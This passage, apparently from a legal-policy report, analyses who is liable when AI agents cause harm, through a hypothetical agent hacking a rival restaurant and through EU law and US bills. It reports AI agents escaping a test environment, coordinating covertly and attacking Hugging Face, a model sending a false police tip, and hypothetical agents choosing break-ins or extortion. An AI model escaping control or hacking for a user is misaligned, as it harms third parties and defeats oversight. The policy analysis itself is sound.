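If a victim proves a defect, Article 13 requires the manufacturer to pay in full even if someone else's act, such as the user's crime, also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer can then try to recover the money from the user if national law allows it. In the United States, by contrast, a company can argue that the crime was a superseding cause.

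The defect must still have caused the damage, so the owner's working password weakens the rival's case as much here as in an American court. A court would presume causation if the damage was typical of the defect, but evidence of the password could rebut that presumption.

### Whose losses count

The rival restaurant's claim under the directive fails even if the agent was defective. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes these rules as a balance between producers and consumers, and only natural persons (human beings) can claim compensation. A company that owns the restaurant therefore has no claim. An individual owner could not recover the lost income either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss on its own.

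Suppose the sabotage did more than cancel bookings. The agent also switched off the rival's freezers, turned on a grill that burned a cook, and wiped the cook's phone:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it, if the agent was defective? |
|---|---|
| 40,000 dollars in lost bookings | No, it is purely financial |
| The rival's deleted booking records | No, the data had a professional use |
| 40,000 dollars' worth of spoiled meat | No, the property had only a professional use |
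| The cook's burns, and wages lost because of them | Yes |
| Family photos deleted from the cook's phone | Yes, unless the cook can restore them free of charge |

Under the directive, it makes no difference whether the agent cancels the bookings or spoils the meat, whereas under American law the spoiled meat would give the rival its best chance against the developer because it is property damage.

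Customers who lose money through their own agents have the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and explains that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money. Member states can't add lost income to the directive's list of damage, because they may not make its rules stricter or looser, but they can allow claims under other parts of their law.

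### The withdrawn directive and national law

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's behaviour if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced what the AI did, and proved that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

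Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have covered claims by businesses and any type of loss that national law recognised. It still might not have helped the rival much in version A. The rival can easily connect the owner's order to the cancellations without it. To use the presumption against the developer, the rival would have had to prove a breach of a duty intended to prevent that kind of damage, and the AI Act contains no obvious duty to protect a restaurant's bookings. The proposal would have been more useful in version C, where it may be very hard to show why the agent acted as it did.

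Some politicians want to try again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. But the centrist groups that usually support the Commission's president disagree about it, Stanciuc reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In that article, a Green member argued that "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for agents that go wrong by themselves. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because an agent that hacks on command is doing what its user asked rather than malfunctioning.

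For now, national law applies where EU law leaves a gap. The German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries shows that AI companies can be liable under national law without special legislation, though that case concerned text an AI wrote rather than actions it took.

The outcome for the bookings may depend on where the rival's restaurant is, because courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. If the restaurant is in Munich, the rival can sue the owner under a German rule against deliberately and immorally causing loss, which covers purely financial harm. A negligence claim against the developer would be much harder, because ordinary German negligence law protects things like health and property but generally not income alone.

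If the restaurant is in Lyon, the rival has a better chance against the developer. The French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by their fault, including carelessness, and has no general exclusion for financial loss. The rival would still have to prove that the developer was at fault, and that a better safeguard would have stopped an owner who already had the password.

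## What do US statutes and bills add?

American legislators have so far added little to what the rival in version A can already claim. One California law stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and laws in California and New York require the largest developers to plan for catastrophes. Several federal bills would go much further, and one would cover lost business income, but none of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Of the federal AI bills that the law firm Steptoe (2026) tracks, only the Take It Down Act had passed by August.

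### What California and New York have enacted

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on injuries involving AI. It therefore covers the restaurant owner, the company that sells the agent and the developer.

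Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In version B, the owner can't defeat the rival's claim by saying that the agent came up with the break-in on its own, but can use much the same facts to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. The law hardly weakens the developer's defence in version A, because the developer would blame the owner rather than the agent, which AB 316 allows.

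The law also creates no new duty of care and no strict liability. It matters most in version C, where no human wanted the cancellations and "the AI did it" is the obvious defense.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers before harm occurs. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

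Some deliberate misuse falls within that definition, such as a user getting expert help to build a biological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, as an agent that hacks for days on one instruction might. A restaurant's bookings would fall far below the 1 billion dollar threshold. The RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. Neither law lets a victim claim compensation.

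### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the recent activity in Congress followed an attack by AI agents that no user had ordered. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an investigation by the research organisation METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

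This was version C on a huge scale, but simpler in one way, because OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents itself. By 30 September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over the attack (linked in Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing to a criminal user, as the developer in version A would, so the rival could learn only a little about its own chances from a ruling against OpenAI.

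On the same day, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Republican Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for serious damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. He was less hopeful about criminal law, because hacking offences require proof of intent.

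LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack, and making those companies strictly liable for serious physical injury or death. The strict liability would not cover purely financial losses, such as a restaurant's lost income from empty tables.

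The senators did hear about deliberate misuse. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network and tried more than 2,800 times to get past its logins. These attackers resemble the restaurant owner much more than OpenAI's researchers do, but the hearing's title was about "rogue AI".

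### Five proposals in Congress

Two of the five main federal proposals on liability and agents date from 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, published a draft of a third shortly before the attack. The other two came in October 2026.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | State of mind | Harms | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers who misuse or substantially modify a system | Carelessness, or no fault for a defective product; intention for misuse | Injury, property damage, financial loss, harm to reputation, distress | Introduced in September 2025 |
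| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Recklessness for operators; for developers, roughly negligence | Damage or loss from hacking | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | None required | Harm that agents cause to others | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Companies that provide registered agents, and large platforms | Breach of set duties | Mainly harm to the agent's own user | Introduced in July 2026, then in committee |
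| RISE Act (Lummis) | Nobody new; it protects developers | Protection ends at recklessness | Errors in professional work | Introduced in June 2025 |

### Treating the user as a developer

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would create federal product liability for AI. Democrat Dick Durbin sponsors it with Hawley, and PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists Peter Welch as joining them in March 2026. The bill would settle whether software is a product. It would also count "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which would remove the main obstacle to the rival's claim against the developer.

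Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability for a defective condition would be strict and would cover systems "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Unlike the preamble to the European Union's product liability directive, the bill does not limit foreseeable misuse to lawful behaviour, so hacking could count.

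The bill also requires proof of proximate cause and, for careless design, normally of a reasonable alternative design, so the owner's crime and working password would hinder the rival's claim as much as they do now.

Under section 102 of the bill, a deployer who "intentionally misuses" an AI system contrary to its intended use, and so causes harm, is liable as if it were the developer. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates a system for their own personal or commercial use, or for use by a third party. This includes the restaurant owner, the company that sells the agent, and a man at home who tells an agent to bombard his former partner with messages. The EU's AI Act would not count that man as a deployer because his use is personal.

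The owner is already liable to the rival under ordinary tort law, so section 102 would mainly make the claim easier to bring. The rival could sue in federal court without arguing over whether lost bookings count as an interruption of service, and could ask for legal fees. The harassed partner could claim for emotional distress. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of victims who can't afford to.

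Section 102 makes the owner liable "as a developer under section 101", but section 101 is about careless designs, missing warnings, broken promises and defects. A court could read this as requiring the rival to prove one of those, which would make no sense when the owner designed nothing. The sponsors presumably meant the misuse itself to be enough for liability.

Under the bill, a use the developer intended is not misuse, even if it is a crime. If someone removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells it on a criminals' forum as a hacking agent, a buyer who hacks with it is using it as intended. Section 102 would therefore not apply to the buyer, though criminal law and ordinary tort law still would.

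It is also unclear whether the rival could sue if a company owns the restaurant. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Unless the sponsors change that section, an incorporated restaurant may have no claim of its own, as under the EU directive.

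### Who pays when the developer can't?

If both the owner and the developer contributed to the harm, the AI LEAD Act would let a court hold them jointly and severally liable. That normally allows a victim to collect the full amount from either one, but the bill limits each person's liability to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Suppose a jury puts 90% of the blame on the owner and 10% on the developer, and the owner is bankrupt. Under a literal reading of the bill, the rival would recover only $4,000 of its $40,000 loss.

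The bill provides more recourse when the developer is the party that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then be liable in the developer's place and seek the money from the developer. This would help the rival if the deployer had built its agent on a foreign company's open-weight model. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal papers.

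The wide definition of deployer is a problem here too. A florist who runs a free foreign model to answer emails is a deployer, so if a defect made the model delete a stranger's files unasked, the stranger could ask a court to hold the florist liable in the developer's place. Under the bill, the deployer "may" be liable, so the court has some discretion, but a narrower definition would be safer.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would reduce the protection companies get from contracts by cancelling terms that waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Its sponsors, Durbin and Hawley, explain in their summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the bill would also apply to any suit begun after it became law, even if the harm came earlier.

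### Reckless operators and careless developers

The AI Agent Accountability Act, Hawley's newer bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is the most directly aimed at agents that hack. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. LaCasse describes plans to introduce the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators had already introduced it.

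For users, the important change is to the state of mind required for liability. Before the senators announced the bill, Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. He also wanted it to be clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

Liability for reckless deployment would make a difference in version B. At present, an owner who only realised that the agent might break in probably escapes a hacking charge. Under Hawley's description, awareness of that risk could be enough to make the owner liable.

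The fuller account by 葉 is less favourable to prosecutors, because it says operators are liable if they know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. A prosecutor who must prove that knowledge is not much better off than today. It is also odd to ask whether an agent was reckless, since recklessness is a human state of mind. For version B, the wording of the final text will matter more than the senators' statements about it.

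Developers would be liable if they know or should know that their agent can hack and they fail to put reasonable safeguards in place. The first condition is easy to meet, because leading developers test for hacking ability and publish the results. Liability would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. This standard is very close to negligence, which is an unusually low bar for a serious crime. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

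If the bill passed in this form, the rival in version A would have a better civil claim against the developer, and a prosecutor could charge a developer that had skipped a basic safeguard. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act currently rules out claims for negligently designed software, so the rival would benefit only if the amendment overrode that exclusion.

Open-weight models would be the hardest cases. A prosecutor might argue that publishing a model with strong hacking capabilities is itself unreasonable, because anyone can then remove its safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defence and make AI more transparent. Threatening developers with prison could have some of the effects of a ban, even if Congress never passed one.

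### Liability despite reasonable care

A draft bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would go further in civil law. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that her CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

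Under the CLAIM Act, the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have to study how OpenAI had built its test environment or show what a more careful company would have done. Deliberate misuse is less simple, as when the restaurant owner gets past a well-designed safeguard. If the Act covers harm that a user ordered, the developer pays even though it did nearly everything right. If a user's crime is a defence, the rival must again rely on the owner, who may have no money.

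A final text would need to specify which of these is meant. It could also make the developer pay first and then let the developer recover the money from the owner, as the EU directive allows where national law permits.

### Agents that owe duties to their users

Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about consumers and competition. It would let users appoint a registered agent to shop, book travel or manage accounts for them, and large online platforms would have to give that agent access on the same terms as the user. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would register the companies that provide these agents and could remove those that break the rules. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by the end of July it was before the Senate Commerce Committee.

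Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, an AI agent would owe its user duties much like those of a trustee. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, act against the user's directions or do something that would foreseeably harm the user, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract could waive these duties.

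None of them protects the rival, because an agent that empties the rival's tables is following its user's directions and causing its user no immediate harm, though the user may risk prison. According to the summary, the bill leaves harm to others for later by directing the FTC to develop proposals on losses to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers even when an agent acts without authorisation.

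Registration could still help catch people who misuse agents. Providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop, and platforms could shut out a provider that repeatedly engages in fraudulent or malicious activity. Agents would also have to keep real-time records of what they do, but the June summary makes an exception when the user has told the agent to delete them. A criminal could use that exception or choose an unregistered agent.

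The bill would only partly resolve disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity, whose shopping assistant Amazon wanted to keep out. A platform could no longer exclude a registered agent just because it belonged to another company. But the bill would have agents connect through a separate interface, and Perplexity's assistant controls the user's own browser, an arrangement the bill does not address.

### A shield for developers

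The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims over errors that their AI makes when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use it in their work. In return, developers would have to publish documents explaining what their models can do and how they are meant to behave. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, NBC News reports, and Lummis's view was that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give.

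Very little of this concerns deliberate misuse. If an accountant's agent gets a client's tax bill wrong, the bill would protect the agent's developer. If the accountant orders the agent to hide the client's money, the agent has made no error, so the protection would not obviously apply. The developer would instead defend itself with ordinary arguments about duty and causation. The protection is even less likely to apply in the restaurant owner's case, because the owner is not practising a profession.

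### Gaps that the proposals leave

The proposals that followed the Hugging Face attack are based on a case in which the developer is the obvious defendant. They therefore do the most for victims who can find no guilty human, and do little to divide the loss between a careless company and a criminal customer. In version A, the rival and the developer would be fighting about that division.

The AI Agent Accountability Act also covers only hacking. It might not apply if someone used an agent to swindle pensioners by phone or stalk a former partner, because the agent may never enter a computer without permission. The AI LEAD Act would cover those harms, but it is a civil law, so nobody could be imprisoned under it.

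In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, published a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A negligence claim must first establish a duty, and it is uncertain whether developers have any duty to protect strangers from their users. Under the draft, the rival could establish one because hacking by users is foreseeable, but it would still have to prove carelessness and causation.

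The AI Kill Switch Act, another response to the July attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That power makes sense against a swarm that its developer can't control, but no government would use it merely because one customer had disrupted a competitor's business for an evening.

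### The administration's position

President Trump's administration would rather have courts apply existing liability law than have Congress write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, has made a similar argument. According to Eastland, Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control.

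On 9 October, a new White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The group threatened no specific penalty. In late September, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". A victim can't sue over a moral commitment, but a company that publicly promises safeguards and doesn't provide them might face a claim for deceiving its customers.

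The administration took a narrower view of developers' liability in its March 2026 legislative framework. According to The Fulcrum, a news site, the framework recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party (here, the user) misuses their tools. The framework does not bind Congress or the courts.

This can be reconciled with Bessent's statement if developers pay when their agents go wrong on their own and users pay when they order the wrongdoing. OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face for its losses, while the rival in version A could claim only from the owner. This split has some moral appeal, since the owner is plainly the worst offender. But it works badly when the owner is bankrupt or anonymous, and it gives developers less reason to add safeguards against crimes they can easily foresee.

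It would also make version B very important. If the owner orders empty tables "by any means" and the agent chooses a break-in, the developer would call this misuse by the user, and the owner would call it a malfunction. A rule that makes one of them liable has to specify whether such a case counts as misuse or malfunction.

### Objections to new liability

*White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the March framework cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability. This objection has some force against a bill that could send executives to prison for lacking "reasonable" safeguards when nobody has agreed what those are. It is weaker against ordinary civil liability, because courts already decide what is reasonable for car makers and hospitals, and a developer that wants certainty could ask Congress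 to specify a standard.

Most Republicans at the September hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep competing or innovating. In principle, an American court would apply the same rules to a Chinese developer whose agent did damage in the United States, but a victim may be unable to collect from a foreign publisher of a free model. New liability would therefore probably cost American companies more. The AI LEAD Act tries to reduce this difference by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative and by allowing deployers to be held liable in place of absent developers. Neither measure does much against someone who downloads a foreign model and runs it at home.

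Ohm gave the best argument for waiting when he praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for its ability to adapt old principles to new situations. But he also recommended strict liability, so he did not conclude that Congress should do nothing. Case-by-case development is also slow. The American lawsuits over violent chatbot users have so far produced very few rulings on duty or causation, and agents change a great deal during a single appeal.

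### Can the states keep their own rules?

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It especially matters here because most tort law is state law, and states have passed AI laws while Congress has mostly debated AI bills.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI policy and set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court. The March framework, which grew out of that order, calls for Congress to override certain state laws, as Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) explains. States would keep laws that protect children, consumers and public safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress to override it or a court to strike it down.

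The most detailed plan for Congress to override state AI laws is bipartisan. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, who later wrote the CLAIM Act, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Other bills would leave states more power. The AI LEAD Act would override only conflicting state laws and let states adopt stronger protections, while Warner's bill would override only inconsistent state laws.

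A bar on laws that target development would most clearly threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they regulate how developers manage the risks of their models. AB 316 looks safer because it concerns what defendants may argue after someone is harmed, and it applies to users as much as to developers. Ordinary negligence and product liability law should be safer still, since it does not single out AI.

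The framework's recommendation on misuse could harm victims more than a three-year pause on new state laws would. If Congress enacted it in a statute overriding state tort law, a judge would have to dismiss even the rival's claim for spoiled meat against a developer that had skipped a basic safeguard. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026, so state courts can still decide what developers owe the people their users harm.

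## Should an AI agent have its own legal duty to refuse?

A legal duty on the agent itself would add little to well-drafted duties on the people and companies behind it. Agents that reliably refused to break the law would help the rival far more, because it would keep its bookings. The main proposal for such a duty seeks both the legal duty and reliable refusal, which are worth judging separately.

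### Loyal agents and henchmen

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents should serve their users only within the law. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its user. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only to keep its user out of trouble.

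They expect AI henchmen to find buyers, because every legal limit blocks something that some customer wants. In one of their hypothetical cases, criminals tell an agent to search an online chat group for people who have just made money in cryptocurrency, and to extort them. The agent itself chooses the victim, a 16-year-old boy whose coins are worth about 100,000 dollars. It makes fake pornography of him and threatens to send it to his family and classmates unless he hands over 90% of the coins.

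A human assistant would have a legal duty to refuse unlawful instructions. American agency law does not require a human agent to obey them, and an agent who does is personally liable. An employer who replaces the assistant with software removes that check on unlawful instructions.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments, because officials are often immune to lawsuits and the threat of damages does little to restrain them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof that agents will obey the law before they receive government power. For private businesses such as the restaurant, the longer article leaves open what lawmakers should require in advance.

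### A duty without a person

O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an AI agent as a "legal actor", which has duties but no rights. They reason that an agent can read a law and adjust its conduct. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to.

Giving an AI agent its own legal duty has few precedents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a precedent. The worst precedent is slavery, under which people had legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues reject it as a model.

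An agent's breach would matter only if it had consequences for someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch possible duties for each person involved:

- A developer could have to take reasonable care to make its agents law-following.
- A deployer could be strictly liable if its agent is not.
- A user could be liable for knowingly using an agent that is not law-following.
- Knowing possession of such an agent could itself be unlawful, with exceptions.

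Courts could award punitive damages against a reckless developer, and regulators could fine companies even if nobody was hurt. Someone talked into a bad contract by a henchman could cancel it. One suggestion is that lawmakers make developers and deployers pay for purely financial losses when their agents act criminally, which would remove the main obstacle to the rival's negligence claim.

All of this requires a human or company that a court can find. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal status is the wrong focus. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act with no identifiable human in that role, and giving the agent legal duties doesn't put one there.

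Many duties depend on a mental element, such as intention or knowledge, and it is disputed whether software has either. O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts infer them from the user's instructions, the developer's training methods and the agent's written reasoning, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Lawmakers could instead write offences for agents that require no mental element. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer a list of factors for deciding when an AI's conduct counts as intentional under a particular doctrine.

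### Actual and fictive duties

O'Keefe's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, says that telling an AI agent to follow the law is currently "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'", because no law applies to either. O'Keefe distinguishes two solutions. Under the actual approach, the law imposes duties on the agent. Under the fictive approach, a court asks whether the act would have been unlawful if a human had done it.

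The fictive approach is easier to adopt because it needs no new legal category. Lawyers already reason this way about the King of England, whose acts they can call lawful or unlawful even though he can't be prosecuted. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, would hold some developers liable when a model does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it.

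O'Keefe's main objection is that agents will do things no human could. Suppose the restaurant owner's agent makes 500 copies of itself, and each copy holds one of the rival's tables for ten minutes and then lets the booking lapse. A diner who did this once would have done nothing wrong, and no diner could do it 500 times at once. The court would have to imagine a person who could, then decide whether that person broke the law. The fiction also fails for new rules that apply only to AI, since a human could never break them.

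Whether an AI agent has actual legal duties or only fictional ones also affects vicarious liability, which normally requires a tort by the employee. Only an agent with actual duties could commit a tort. O'Keefe accepts that lawmakers could use the fiction here too, by imposing vicarious liability for acts that would be torts if the agent had legal duties.

This advantage of the actual approach seems small to me. The English legal statement rules out vicarious liability for AI tools because a tool is not a person, and a "legal actor" would not be a person either. Under both approaches, a legislature would probably have to extend vicarious liability to AI agents. It could do so in one sentence, by making a business liable for its agent's act whenever it would be liable for the same act by an employee. Courts could apply that rule without deciding whether the software had legal duties of its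 own.

Giving the agent actual legal duties could even help the owner in version A. Innocent agency applies because the agent cannot be guilty. If a statute treated the agent as the offender, a defence lawyer could argue that the rule no longer applied. The owner could probably still be convicted as an accessory, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not want the agent's duties to shield anyone, but the statute ought to rule that out explicitly.

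Neither approach settles which human should pay. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy huge quantities of copyrighted material. A court could easily find that a human researcher who did this had infringed copyright, but the user asked for nothing illegal and didn't know about the copying.

### Risky agents without intentions

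Ayres and Balkin would give the agent no duties. They regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect other people, so they think the law should set standards for the users, designers and hosts. Their basic rule is that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. A company that replaces its human financial advisers with software, for example, would still owe its clients the very high standard of care required of advisers.

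Where a rule depends on intent, they would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would then ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it had acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers a defendant's state of mind. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a mistaken prosecution. Software has no such fear and no freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective test.

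Ayres and Balkin's argument works well for damages but is much less convincing for prison, because the person imprisoned would be a human, who does have freedom to lose. They discuss defamation and copyright in detail, but not hacking prosecutions, and they accept that a human user's own intentions still count.

### Whose law, and how certain?

O'Keefe and colleagues set their examples within US jurisdiction to keep the analysis simple, but agents routinely act across borders. In 2011, a Thai court imprisoned Joe Gordon, an American, for insulting the king. He had posted translated extracts from a banned biography while living in Colorado, where doing so was legal. An agent that obeyed the laws of every country with a claim over its user would have refused to help him, and the most restrictive governments would set the limits for everyone. If the agent instead obeyed only the law of its user's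 location, users could easily deceive it, and it might ignore the law that protects a victim abroad.

Limiting the duty to wrongs that most countries punish, such as hacking, fraud and extortion, would avoid many of these conflicts. O'Keefe and colleagues already think the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law matter most. These conflicts are easier to handle under Ayres and Balkin's approach, because courts have long-standing rules for choosing which country's law governs a claim and can apply them afterwards, when they know the facts.

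Unjust laws are a harder case. Suppose a gay couple in a country that criminalises their relationship ask an agent to book a hotel room discreetly. An agent that strictly followed the law would refuse. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get round rules, and calls this a failure of moral reasoning when the rule is deeply unjust or comes from an illegitimate authority. Philosophy of Computing's summary of the study, also titled *Blind Refusal*, says developers should train models to recognise when a rule does not deserve obedience.

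The case for following the law depends on where the law comes from. O'Keefe and colleagues defend it as the most legitimate source of values in a republic, where voters choose the legislature and independent judges can strike down its statutes. Their argument does not support obeying a dictator. They also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, so they do not ask for perfect obedience.

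O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that when the law is unclear, an agent could act on its prediction of how a court would rule, as American federal judges do on unsettled questions of state law. The prediction would have to leave out improper considerations, such as whether the agent could bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how unstable such predictions can be. After a judge's decision in March 2026, a cautious shopping agent would have stayed out of Amazon accounts unless Amazon gave permission. After the appeals court disagreed in August, the agent could reasonably have gone back in. A ruling like the first spreads slowly and unevenly among human shoppers, but one judge could change the conduct of millions of law-following agents overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore send such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random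 from around the country.

### Lawful but unethical instructions

An AI agent that follows the law could still carry out unethical instructions. For example, a son who does not want to visit his sick father could have his agent write letters that invent business trips. This breaks no law, so someone would have to decide that the lie is bad enough to be stopped.

For now, developers decide what their AI agents refuse to do. One principle in Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list used to train its model Claude, was to choose the response least associated with "any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Manipulation is often legal, so that principle went further than the law. Users may welcome such limits in general but object to particular ones. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of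 other races. Many people complained that employees at a few companies were imposing their politics on everyone else.

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that law is a better source of limits than a developer's ethics. Elected bodies make law, it is usually more precise than a moral principle, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly criticises current methods for neglecting broad social interests and people's conflicting values. But O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that legal limits are enough, and the father's case suggests why they might not be.

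Unlike a statute, a developer's usage rules can cover conduct that is merely cruel, apply in every country at once and change within a day. If the son breaks them, the company can close his account. But the rules cannot make his letters a crime, and they ordinarily give his father no right to sue. They also have little force against someone running an open-weight model at home.

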